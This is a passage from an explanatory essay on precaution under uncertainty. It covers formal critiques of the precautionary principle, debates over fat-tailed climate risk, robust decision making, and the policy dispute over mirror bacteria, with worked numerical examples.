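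- **Trade-off.** In at least one case, an action that is sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe is still acceptable, perhaps because it is also much more likely to turn out well.

A hypothetical country must choose between two crops. The old one has a 1% chance of catastrophic failure, a 98% chance of a poor harvest and a 1% chance of a good one. The new one has a 2% chance of catastrophic failure, a 1% chance of a poor harvest and a 97% chance of a good one. If an extra percentage point counts as "sufficiently more likely", weak precaution forbids the new crop whatever its benefits. Anyone who would allow the new crop, or any similar choice, has to reject weak precaution as a universal rule.

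Critics of Peterson replied that his proofs assumed too much. He required people to be able to rank all outcomes and compare all probabilities, but the principle is meant for cases in which they cannot. Stewart removes both requirements and shows that the contradictions remain. In this version, one event counts as more likely than another only if every probability estimate still under consideration agrees, so many pairs of events may have no ranking. People also need not rank values such as human life and the survival of a species against each other. They only have to find at least one option acceptable in every choice they face.

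Steel objected to Peterson's original trade-off premise, which required some increase in the chance of catastrophe to be balanced exactly by better prospects elsewhere. He thought any figure chosen for this balance would be arbitrary. Stewart's version requires only one acceptable trade-off, not an exact balance. But his proof has less force where deep uncertainty is greatest. If experts disagree about whether a GM crop or a ban is more likely to lead to catastrophe, weak precaution does not rule out either, so a government could not use it to choose between them.

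Taleb and colleagues can avoid the contradiction by refusing every trade-off that involves ruin, which is consistent but very demanding. Stirling can avoid it by saying that the principle guides an investigation and was never a formal rule of choice.

Stewart suggests a third rule. The decision-maker keeps only the options that have the highest expected value on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities, then chooses the one whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose that estimates of the chance that a GM crop is dangerous run from 0.1% to 10%. Full approval brings a benefit of 50, and a loss of 1,000 if the crop is dangerous. Approval for small, monitored areas brings a benefit of 30, and a loss of 100 if the crop is dangerous. A ban brings neither benefit nor loss.

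| Option | Expected value at 0.1% | Expected value at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval | 49 | −50 |
| Limited approval | 29.9 | 20 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

The first step removes the ban because it is never the best option. Full approval is best at the low estimate and limited approval at the high one. The second step selects limited approval, because 20 is better than −50. Steel and Paul Bartha have proposed reversing the order, so that people avoid catastrophe first and consider benefits afterwards. Their rule would favour the ban if even the smaller loss counted as a catastrophe. The choice between the two procedures depends on whether people should use caution only to choose among otherwise reasonable options, or put it before everything else.

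### The study of alleged false alarms

Critics of the principle often say that it leads governments to regulate harmless things. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 report. They searched scientific and policy writing for cases that someone had called a false alarm and interviewed experts on regulation, which produced 88 cases. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted against a threat that later evidence showed to be absent or minor.

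Only four cases qualified as false alarms: the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and measures against a feared return of the 1970 maize blight. In some of the other cases, the risk turned out to be real. In others, scientists had not settled the question, or no government had acted on the alarm. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is a poor reason to reject precaution.

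The study shows that many of the critics' favourite examples are bad ones, but its figure of 4 in 88, or about 5%, can't be taken as the rate of false alarms among all precautionary measures. The sample consists of alleged false alarms, and nobody knows how many other measures were mistaken but never called false alarms. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to list all the precautionary measures that governments took in some period and follow up a random selection.

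The unsettled cases are a further difficulty, because a ban, like the early rules on recombinant DNA, can delay the research that would show whether it is needed. The United States could learn from its own fields that insect-resistant maize was not wiping out monarch butterflies. A country that had never allowed the maize would have needed evidence from elsewhere, and without it the ban could have remained an unsettled case indefinitely, never counted as a false alarm.

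## Extreme global warming and the weight of the unlikely end of the range

The harm from industrial greenhouse gases is established, whereas researchers have found only limited problems after thirty years of genetically modified crops. The gases trap heat, so the Earth takes in more energy than it sends back to space. Carbon Brief's *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming* puts the difference at 1.12 watts per square metre for 2013–25, and notes that it would be close to zero without human influence. Since warming is already established, the open questions are how bad it could become and how much governments should spend to avoid outcomes that will probably never happen.

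### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's average temperature would eventually rise if carbon dioxide in the air doubled from its pre-industrial level and stayed there. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gave a best estimate of 3°C and a 90% range of 2 to 5°C. Cooper and Armour (2024), in *Ice-age analysis suggests worst-case global warming is less likely*, report that recent work has essentially ruled out values below about 2°C, but that scientists still debate the upper end.

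The upper end is harder to pin down because of feedbacks. Warming melts ice and changes clouds, for example, which causes more warming. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, uses a standard simplified formula:

climate sensitivity = 1.2°C ÷ (1 − g).

Without feedbacks, a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause 1.2°C of warming, and g measures how strongly feedbacks amplify it. If g is estimated at 0.6, the sensitivity, or total warming from a doubling, is 3°C. If the true value of g is 0.4, the sensitivity is only one degree lower, at 2°C, but if it is 0.8, the sensitivity is three degrees higher, at 6°C. Underestimating g is therefore more dangerous than overestimating it by the same amount, because it causes a larger error in the predicted warming and that error hides additional warming.

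Evidence from the distant past recently seemed to favour a high climate sensitivity. About three million years ago, in the Pliocene, the air contained roughly as much carbon dioxide as it does today. New reconstructions put that period at about 4°C warmer than pre-industrial times, a degree more than scientists had thought, which suggested a sensitivity of 4.8°C. But Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026), in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, found that smaller ice sheets, more vegetation and a different arrangement of land, as well as carbon dioxide, had warmed the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic, which thinned the low clouds that reflect sunlight. In all five atmospheric models they used, these conditions amplified warming more than a modern doubling of carbon dioxide would. Allowing for this, they estimated a sensitivity of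 2.8°C, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 4.0°C.

Other recent work suggests more warming. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied the short-term response, the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after a steady rise but the oceans have not yet caught up. They argue that natural variability held temperatures down between 1981 and 2014, the years scientists had used to judge which climate models ran too hot. Their estimate of the short-term response is 2.25°C, compared with the IPCC's 1.8°C, according to Aris (2026) in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues included the record heat of 2023 and 2024 and still got about 1.8°C. The short-term response is lower than the final one, so a value of 2.25°C would fit more easily with a sensitivity above 2.8°C than below it.

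Warming also depends on how much people emit. Climate modellers recently cut their highest scenario for 2100 from 4.6°C to 3.3°C because coal use had not grown as the older scenarios assumed and renewable energy had become cheaper (Aris 2026, *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time*). This makes extreme warming less likely, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to a given amount of carbon dioxide.

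### How a tail can dominate a decision

Suppose that each further degree of warming is half as likely as the one before but three times as costly. Each degree then adds 1.5 times as much to the expected loss as the previous one. If the first degree adds 1, the total is

1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375 + …,

which grows without limit. After ten degrees it has passed 113, and the tenth degree, the least likely, accounts for a third of that. Now suppose that each further degree is only a tenth as likely as the one before and still three times as costly. The total is

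1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + … ≈ 1.43.

The first degree now supplies 70% of the expected loss, and an analyst could ignore everything beyond the third degree without much error.

The losses were the same in both examples, but the probabilities fell at different speeds. In a thin tail, such as that of the bell curve, probabilities fall at least exponentially, meaning by at least a constant factor at each step. In a fat tail, they fall more slowly. In the first example, the temperatures have a thin tail because their probability halves with each degree, while the losses have a fat tail because a loss three times as large is always half as likely. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, describes this as a race between falling probabilities and rising damage.

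Data from the middle of the range cannot easily show whether the tail is thin or fat. Weitzman fitted a bell curve and a fat-tailed curve to the same estimate, with a 50% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 3°C and a 15% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C. The chance of climate sensitivity above 10°C was 1.4% on the fat-tailed curve and less than one in a million on the bell curve.

The narrower range from 2026 shrinks both tails but leaves a similar gap between them. If the same two kinds of curve are fitted to Cooper and colleagues' median of 2.8°C and 5% chance of more than 4.0°C, the chance of more than 6°C is about 1 in 270 with the fat-tailed curve and 1 in 170,000 with the thin-tailed one.

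The IPCC calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its probability is 5% or less. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) points out that most dangers people insure against, such as a car crash in a given year, are extremely unlikely by this definition. He attributes about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes this unlikely.

### The dismal theorem

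Weitzman's 2009 paper contains a proof that the unlikely end can overwhelm everything else in a calculation of costs and benefits. He called it the dismal theorem. It rests on three assumptions:

- **Unknown spread.** Nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread around the average.
- **Limited data.** People learn about the spread from a finite number of observations, and nothing they knew beforehand rules out a very large one.
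- **Unbounded losses.** As people become poorer, each extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable to them, and this value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

The first two assumptions produce a fat tail. Even if the outcomes follow a bell curve, someone who doesn't know its width has to average over many curves, some of them very wide. The average has a fatter tail than a bell curve of known width. More observations make the tail thinner, but it stays fat after any finite number of them, because disasters are too rare to provide much data.

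The third assumption makes the fat tail decisive. Let c be future consumption as a share of today's. Economists often take the value of an extra unit to be c^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people who have lost half their consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99%. Let y be the natural logarithm of c, and f(y) its probability density. Apart from a discount for time, the expected value of an extra unit in the future is

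∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy.

As consumption falls towards zero, y falls towards minus infinity and e^(−ηy) grows exponentially. The probability shrinks only as a power of y, so the integral is infinite. Taken literally, this means society should give up almost everything it has now to make the future slightly safer.

Weitzman avoided an infinite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, which represents the death of civilisation, and linking it to how much people would pay to avoid that death. But the theorem shows that, for any finite amount of data, the expected value grows without limit as this minimum approaches zero. The ruin argument against GM crops assumes from the start that ruin is infinitely bad, whereas Weitzman derived his infinity from an ordinary calculation of expected value.

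Weitzman's practical aim was to criticize the standard economic models of climate change. In a leading one, 10°C of warming reduces world output by 19%. If the economy grew by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss would leave people 44 times richer than today instead of 55 times, which is equivalent to cutting annual growth from 2% to 1.9%. Weitzman cites a study of heat stress which found that, with 11 to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where the heat could sometimes kill a person within about six hours. However, William Nordhaus, who created the model, never meant its damage formula to apply to such temperatures.

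### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, rejects Weitzman's assumption that losses are unbounded. Suppose an asteroid might destroy all consumption and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Weitzman's assumption implies that society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰. Nordhaus thinks losing everything would be extremely bad but not infinitely bad, just as people put a finite value on reducing their own risk of death.

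The integral supports him. When y is −20, all of humanity, which now produces roughly $100 trillion a year, would be living on a total of about $200,000 a year. The infinity comes from even worse outcomes, in which everyone would already be dead.

Nordhaus also rejects the assumption that prior knowledge places no limit on the spread. Scientists' knowledge of climate sensitivity comes largely from physics, and he estimated an upper limit of about 12°C from ice cores covering 400,000 years. He adds that Weitzman overstated the tail by averaging the upper limits of 22 studies instead of combining the studies first and then calculating a limit. Independent studies together contain more information than any one of them.

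He then looked for fat tails in economic history. Among 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, severe falls in output over a decade became rarer quickly enough that the expected value of an extra unit would be infinite only if η were at least about 4, which he considers higher than people's normal aversion to risk. This evidence is weaker than his point about the asteroid, because a country ruined by war can trade with its neighbours and receive aid, but after a worldwide collapse no one outside could help. A limit on temperature also doesn't limit the damage unless someone knows how much damage 12°C would do.

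Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that there are good reasons to expect a fat tail and rejects only the unbounded value of consumption. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. In his simple model, consumption falls to 1/(1 + T) of its present level after T degrees of warming, and the value of an extra unit stops rising at some temperature. With η equal to 2, his formulas give these expected values, where 1 is the value with no warming:

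| Temperature at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | 13.0 | No limit |

If the value stops rising at 5°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on prevention than the fat-tailed one. It gives a 36% chance of at least 2°C of warming, compared with 23% for the fat-tailed one, and these moderate outcomes matter more once the value of extreme outcomes is capped. Pindyck concludes that whether a tail is fat does not by itself determine how much to spend.

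He also warns that preventing other catastrophes would draw on the same money. If society faced twelve possible disasters and would pay 10% of its income to avoid each one considered alone, the total would be 120%. Calculating what to pay for one disaster at a time will therefore overstate what society can afford.

Weitzman replied that removing the infinity does not solve the underlying problem. In the earlier example, where each further degree halves the probability and triples the loss, the total is about 18 if losses stop growing after the fifth degree and about 152 if they stop after the tenth. Both totals are finite, but the second is about eight times the first, and nobody knows where losses would stop growing.

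Weitzman illustrated the same problem with the value that Americans put on reducing their risk of death, which implies that a life is worth about 200 years of average income. On that basis, if there were a 1 in 20 chance that warming would end humanity, each person should pay about ten years' income to prevent it. He admitted that this calculation had serious flaws. If the chance were 1 in 2,000, the same reasoning would have each person pay about five weeks' income.

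The critics are right that the theorem does not justify unlimited spending, but even a finite answer can depend on a guess about the tail, as Weitzman argued. The two sides disagree less about policy than one would expect from the mathematics. Weitzman thought that fat tails favour larger cuts in emissions but could not say how much larger. Pindyck wrote that governments should act quickly if warming above 10°C would be catastrophic and has a significant probability, and that they need no theory of tails to reach that conclusion.

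### Robust decision making

Analysts who can't agree on the odds of extreme warming still need a way to choose a policy. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, suggests taking a weighted average of the best and worst plausible cases. If one credible model predicts a loss of $1 billion and another predicts $10 billion, a fairly pessimistic official might give the worse case a weight of 0.7 and plan for a loss of $7.3 billion. This method is easy to explain, but people who disagreed about the odds will probably disagree about the weight.

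Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American research organisation, developed a different approach, which they set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). In robust decision making, analysts start with a proposed plan and look for the conditions that would make it fail:

1. With the people affected, they list the available actions, the uncertain factors and the measures of success, and build a computer model that connects them.
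2. They simulate each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions. They do not need to say how likely each future is.
3. They use statistical software to find what the failures have in common, such as low rainfall combined with high demand.
4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions, test it again, and compare what each version costs.

The aim is a plan that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any. One measure is regret, or how far a plan falls short of the best choice for a given future. In this example with made-up losses, the adaptive plan starts with moderate emissions cuts and deepens them if warming is severe.

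| Plan | Loss if warming is mild | Loss if warming is severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cuts | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Drastic cuts | 40 | 45 | 30 |
| Adaptive plan | 15 | 55 | 10 |

The adaptive plan is never the best in hindsight, but it is never much worse than the best. It is therefore the choice under the minimax regret rule, which picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. It also has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of severe warming is between 10% and about 71%, so people with very different estimates of that chance could agree on it.

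Lempert, Bankes and the climate scientist Michael Schlesinger had tested this idea in 1996 by simulating climate policies across many possible futures, including some with abrupt climate change and some with breakthroughs in clean energy. Policies of doing little or of stabilising emissions each worked well when their assumptions held but could fail badly when they didn't. A policy that adjusted to observations avoided the severe failures.

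### A water plan for southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water, some of it from northern California, to about 800,000 people east of Los Angeles. In 2005 the agency adopted a long-term plan that relied on more groundwater and recycled water. In a study published in 2010, Lempert and his RAND colleague David Groves tested the plan in hundreds of simulated futures, varying factors such as the climate, demand, and the success of the recycling programme.

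The plan led to high costs when three conditions occurred together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported supplies more than expected, and less rain soaked into the local groundwater. The agency could watch for all three.

Lempert and Groves then let the simulated agency check its supplies at intervals and invest more if it foresaw a shortage. This change alone removed 72% of the high-cost outcomes. The agency removed more than 80% by expanding underground storage and recycling sooner, continuing to monitor supplies, and adding efficiency measures and stormwater capture if needed.

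These are percentages of simulations, so they do not mean the agency's risk fell by 80%. If the remaining failures occurred in the most likely futures, the risk would have fallen much less. The result is still useful, because managers who disagreed about the future climate could see which investments helped in most of the futures tested.

### Futures missing from the list

Analysts can find a plan's weaknesses only in the futures they simulate. If the water model left out an earthquake that cut off imported supplies, running it more times would not reveal that danger. The designers of Castle Bravo could have varied every number in their calculations and still have missed the reaction in lithium-7, because it was not in the model. A large set of simulations can create false confidence, since it may look like a thorough test even when every run shares the same mistaken assumption.

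Extreme warming presents the same difficulty. Analysts who simulate climate sensitivities from 2 to 5°C may find several robust plans. If they extend the range to 12°C, almost every plan may fail in some future, and they must then decide whether those futures are credible enough to count. Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed over much the same question.

A flexible plan offers some protection against surprises if people can still change course when one comes. A water agency can build another recycling plant within a few years, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for much longer, which reduces the value of waiting to see how bad warming becomes. Before industrialization, its concentration was 280 parts per million. Weitzman cites calculations that if it reached 800 and all emissions then stopped, it would still be about 650 a century later and about 500 after a thousand years.

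## The attempt to stop mirror bacteria before anyone can make them

Biologists have tried to stop mirror bacteria at least ten years before most of them expect anyone to be able to make one. By comparison, governments began to negotiate over greenhouse gases after industry had been emitting them for more than a century. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life. It might infect people, animals and plants whose immune systems failed to recognise it, and its natural predators might be unable to digest it. Nobody can test these fears on a real mirror bacterium without first making one.

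### Why a mirror cell might be dangerous

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Both contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but turning one never makes it match the other. Chemists call this property chirality. Living things almost always use only one form of each kind of molecule. Their DNA is right-handed and their proteins are left-handed, for reasons nobody knows. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once, so a mirror cell could only come from a laboratory.

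With suitable food and no other life around, a mirror bacterium should live exactly as its ordinary counterpart does, but it would interact differently with other organisms. Immune cells detect many invaders by molecules that fit the cells' receptors, and a mirror molecule may fit no better than a left hand fits a right glove. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Phages, the viruses that kill many bacteria, could not infect mirror ones. The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, who co-wrote the 2024 article, called this "absolutely 100 percent sure" in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025).

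Adamala and colleagues "cannot rule out" a worst case in which a mirror bacterium invades many ecosystems and kills a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Someone would first have to make the cell. It would then have to escape, find enough food it could use, grow inside its hosts despite their defences, and spread faster than people could stop it. New drugs and resistant crops might protect some patients and fields, but nobody could protect every forest and ocean.

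They also doubt that containment would be enough for mirror bacteria, although it allowed most recombinant DNA research to resume after Asilomar. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a substance that does not exist in nature, but the bacterium might evolve to survive without that substance, or someone might deliberately build a version that doesn't need it.

Mirror bacteria are therefore a plausible threat, with a specific mechanism but no agreed probability. Michael Kay, a co-author, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that "we don't have enough information to make a definitive estimate" of the risk.

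### From a funding proposal to a warning

In the nineteenth century, the French chemist Louis Pasteur imagined a mirror version of life. In 1992, chemists made the first mirror protein, and others warned in *Science* that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life". Few biologists followed up on the warning, because such organisms seemed far off.

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met near Washington for four days to suggest ambitious research to the National Science Foundation, an American government funder. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that mirror bacteria became one of their leading ideas. The cells might teach biologists about the origin of life and serve as factories for drugs that the body breaks down slowly. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass,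 who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the foundation then awarded $4 million to a group that planned to "design, construct and safely deploy" mirror cells. Chinese and German funders supported related work.

Glass later noticed that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist had attended. The researchers working on the subject knew little about one another's progress. Chemists were making ever larger mirror molecules, while biologists were learning to assemble artificial cells from ordinary molecules, so each group could assume that the other half of the problem was much further from a solution. A danger that nobody had studied looked remote, as in Schelling's account of Pearl Harbor.

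Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was one of the first to study the risk from mirror bacteria. He had already warned about gene drives, a technique he had pioneered for spreading a genetic change through a wild population. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, paid for his research into biological risks, including mirror life. In February 2022 he explained his fears to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none, and neither did the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he consulted.

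### Asking experts to refute the danger

By early 2024, these conversations had become an organised inquiry, whose members asked experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, at first saw no problem, because the body can make antibodies against any shape. Then he realised that before the body makes them, immune cells must detect the invader and take hold of it, and the molecules they use for both tasks are chiral. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had shared the 2019 grant, also changed her mind.

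In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. Most had initially doubted that such bacteria could pose a major risk, and some had long hoped to make them. The warning is more credible because they were arguing against work that could have advanced their own careers.

Víctor de Lorenzo, a Spanish biotechnologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *More than thirty scientists warn in Science* (2024), said the warning reminded him of a "firefighter-pyromaniac paradox", in which scientists light a fire, warn of it and then offer to lead the response. He also complained that almost all the authors came from the United States or its orbit. The 38 signatures do not show what biologists in general believe, because experts whom the inquiry failed to convince had no reason to sign.

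A failed attempt at refutation is stronger evidence when a refutation would have been easy to find. Suppose someone starts with a 2% belief that mirror bacteria would be catastrophic. If they would actually be harmless, experts might have had an 80% chance of discovering why. If they would be catastrophic, there is no valid refutation to discover. After the experts have searched and found nothing, the belief should rise to

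0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 0.09, or about 9%.

But the decisive flaw might only show up in experiments that nobody has done. If the experts had just a 20% chance of finding it by reasoning, the belief should rise to

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.8) ≈ 0.025, or about 2.5%.

The inquiry probably falls between these two examples. Known chemistry is enough to establish that phages would not infect mirror bacteria, but not how the bacteria would fare in soil or in a lung.

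### Objections to the warning

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, makes mirror molecules and thinks mirror organisms are too far off to justify limits on basic research. Zhu (2025) points out in *Nature* that a cell has hundreds to thousands of kinds of components, and that biologists have not yet worked out the structure of many of them. His group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest yet. Nobody has assembled a self-replicating cell, even from ordinary parts taken from living bacteria.

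Most estimates put mirror bacteria years away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* says they are 10 to 30 years off and would cost about half a billion dollars to make. The geneticist George Church, who signed the *Science* article, told Harvard Magazine that making them would take less than a year, but few of his colleagues seem to agree. A longer wait would delay the danger without making a mirror bacterium any less harmful once somebody had built it.

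Zhu's stronger point is that a broad restriction could hold back useful drugs. Enzymes in the body do not easily break down mirror molecules, so mirror drugs can last much longer, and they usually provoke a milder immune reaction. Researchers are developing dozens of such molecules to treat cancer, infections and other diseases. Zhu compares early limits on this field to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. He argues that if a possibility this remote justified a moratorium, so would many dangers in chemistry, physics and computer science. That would follow only for dangers with an equally specific mechanism and a remedy that gives up as little. Much of Zhu's argument is aimed at a wider ban than the one Adamala and colleagues proposed, since they want no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules.

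Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror bacteria would do the harm others fear. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he predicted that they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage". Much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. Adamala and colleagues accept this would be a handicap but think freedom from predators could outweigh it.

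They disagree about whether mirror bacteria would multiply faster than they died. Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond double every day, and predators and viruses kill half of them every day, so their numbers stay level. Mirror bacteria, which would have less to eat, might double only every four days. If almost nothing killed them, they would still multiply about a thousandfold in 40 days. If a fifth of them died each day for some other reason, such as starvation, they would disappear. Nobody has measured how fast mirror bacteria would grow or die, because none exist.

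Other critics question whether immune systems would miss a mirror bacterium. Bacteria are covered in sugar chains called glycans, which occur in both left- and right-handed forms in nature, and immune systems can recognise both. A whole mirror cell might therefore provoke a stronger reaction than a mirror protein alone. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist in Barcelona, suggested that mirror bacteria might also interact too little with ordinary hosts to invade them.

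Researchers can investigate much of this safely by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland that this "shouldn't be hard to check" with a laboratory and some funding. The centre has listed such experiments, which could show whether immune cells detect mirror molecules, but not whether the whole immune system would defeat an infection by living mirror bacteria.

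### The dispute over mirror ribosomes

Almost nobody in this debate defends making mirror bacteria. Zhu himself has joined an effort to prevent the creation of any molecule or organism, mirror or not, that could endanger health or the environment. In practice, people disagree about how far short of a living cell researchers should stop.

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody make a full set of mirror genes or of the mirror proteins needed for a cell. Much of the argument since has been about the ribosome, the structure in every cell that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome could produce mirror proteins far more efficiently than chemists can. That would help drug developers, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Adamala thinks the natural place to stop is before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, because she expects the remaining steps to a mirror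 cell to be fairly straightforward.

Zhu has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and expects to need several more years. It would make only short peptides and small proteins, so he sees a wide gap between it and a living organism. Both his research and the credibility of those who issued the warning depend on whether he is right. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop at which Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, although he doubts that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. Other participants pointed out that significant obstacles might remain even after one was built. Fady would rather nobody made one, but he could accept mirror ribosomes that work outside cells if their makers never put them into a living or synthetic cell.

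Zhu proposes a later checkpoint, when someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. Governments would then write rules to prevent harmful mirror organisms. He expects there would still be time, because a mirror version would be much harder to make. Scientists could meanwhile learn more and develop better safeguards. The plan fails if legislation takes longer than the remaining research. The European Union took eight years to replace its court's 2018 rule on gene-edited plants, and an agreement on mirror life would have to cover many more countries.

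Whether to build mirror ribosomes depends on how much they would add to the danger. Suppose there is a 50% chance that mirror bacteria would be catastrophic if released. If building a mirror ribosome raises by one percentage point the chance that someone eventually creates and releases them, it adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. If it raises that chance by ten points, it adds 5 points. Zhu and Adamala could agree completely about mirror bacteria and still disagree about ribosomes, because they differ over how much building one would raise the chance of the bacteria being created and released.

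### What institutions have done

In February 2025, researchers, funders and policymakers at the fiftieth-anniversary meeting of the Asilomar conference signed an appeal on mirror life. According to Think Global Health, the appeal opposed creating mirror life unless later studies gave convincing evidence that the dangers would not be severe. Like the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, this places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead. That burden is heavy because the most direct proof of safety would require creating the organism.

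UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders announced that they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. The group that published the warning in *Science* believes nobody is now actively trying to make one.

The National Academies workshop produced less agreement. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that grew out of the warning, had requested the workshop. Participants generally saw great promise and little risk in mirror molecules, but stressed the lack of evidence for judging the threat from mirror cells. James Smith, who leads the fund, asked for unambiguous technical milestones at which researchers would stop and review the evidence. Romy Chakraborty, another participant, thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk.

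*Mirror Life*, a brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, describes the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". It recommends a global forum to agree on red lines before anyone can cross them. At a Geneva panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the science adviser Gérard Escher also argued for a few clear, narrow limits rather than broad rules that try to anticipate every danger.

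The most concrete step is a US policy, dated 20 July 2026, that prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The government released it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The ban covers research that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. A footnote to the first of the seven in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) reads, "This includes creation of mirror organisms." Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

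The policy prohibits funding outright for the creation of mirror organisms, but not for mirror biology as a whole, and it does not mention ribosomes. Research that only has the potential to produce a forbidden result needs an independent review before the government will fund it. Research has that potential if experts would expect the result with "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they would consider it "technically possible, but highly unlikely". A mirror ribosome project might or might not need a review, depending on whether the experts agreed with Adamala or with Zhu.

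The policy has two large gaps. It does not prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern takes part. It also does not yet prohibit privately funded work, and the government says that doing so would require new legislation. Other critics consider the policy too broad. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports a warning from the American Society for Microbiology that it would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. That objection concerns research on infectious disease and is not an argument for making mirror bacteria.

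### One choice under several rules

Someone deciding whether to allow work on mirror bacteria has no reliable probability of catastrophe, but can still compare the choices that different decision rules lead to. Suppose that allowing the work brings a benefit of 10 if mirror bacteria are harmless and a loss of 1,000 if they are catastrophic, and that a fully effective ban brings 0 either way.

If p is the chance of catastrophe, the expected value of allowing the work is

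10 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 10 − 1,010p.

This is below zero when p is greater than 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1%. So people who put the danger at 2% or at 60% should support the ban, while someone who puts it at 0.5% should not.

Maximin and minimax regret are decision rules that don't require probabilities. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest.

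| Option | If harmless | If catastrophic | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 10 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Both rules favour the ban. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, −1,000 if the work is allowed and 0 if it is banned, so it would still favour the ban if the work could bring a benefit of a million, or if the worst possible loss were 1. Minimax regret compares a missed benefit of 10 with an avoidable loss of 1,000, so it would favour allowing the work if the benefit rose above 1,000 or the loss fell below 10.

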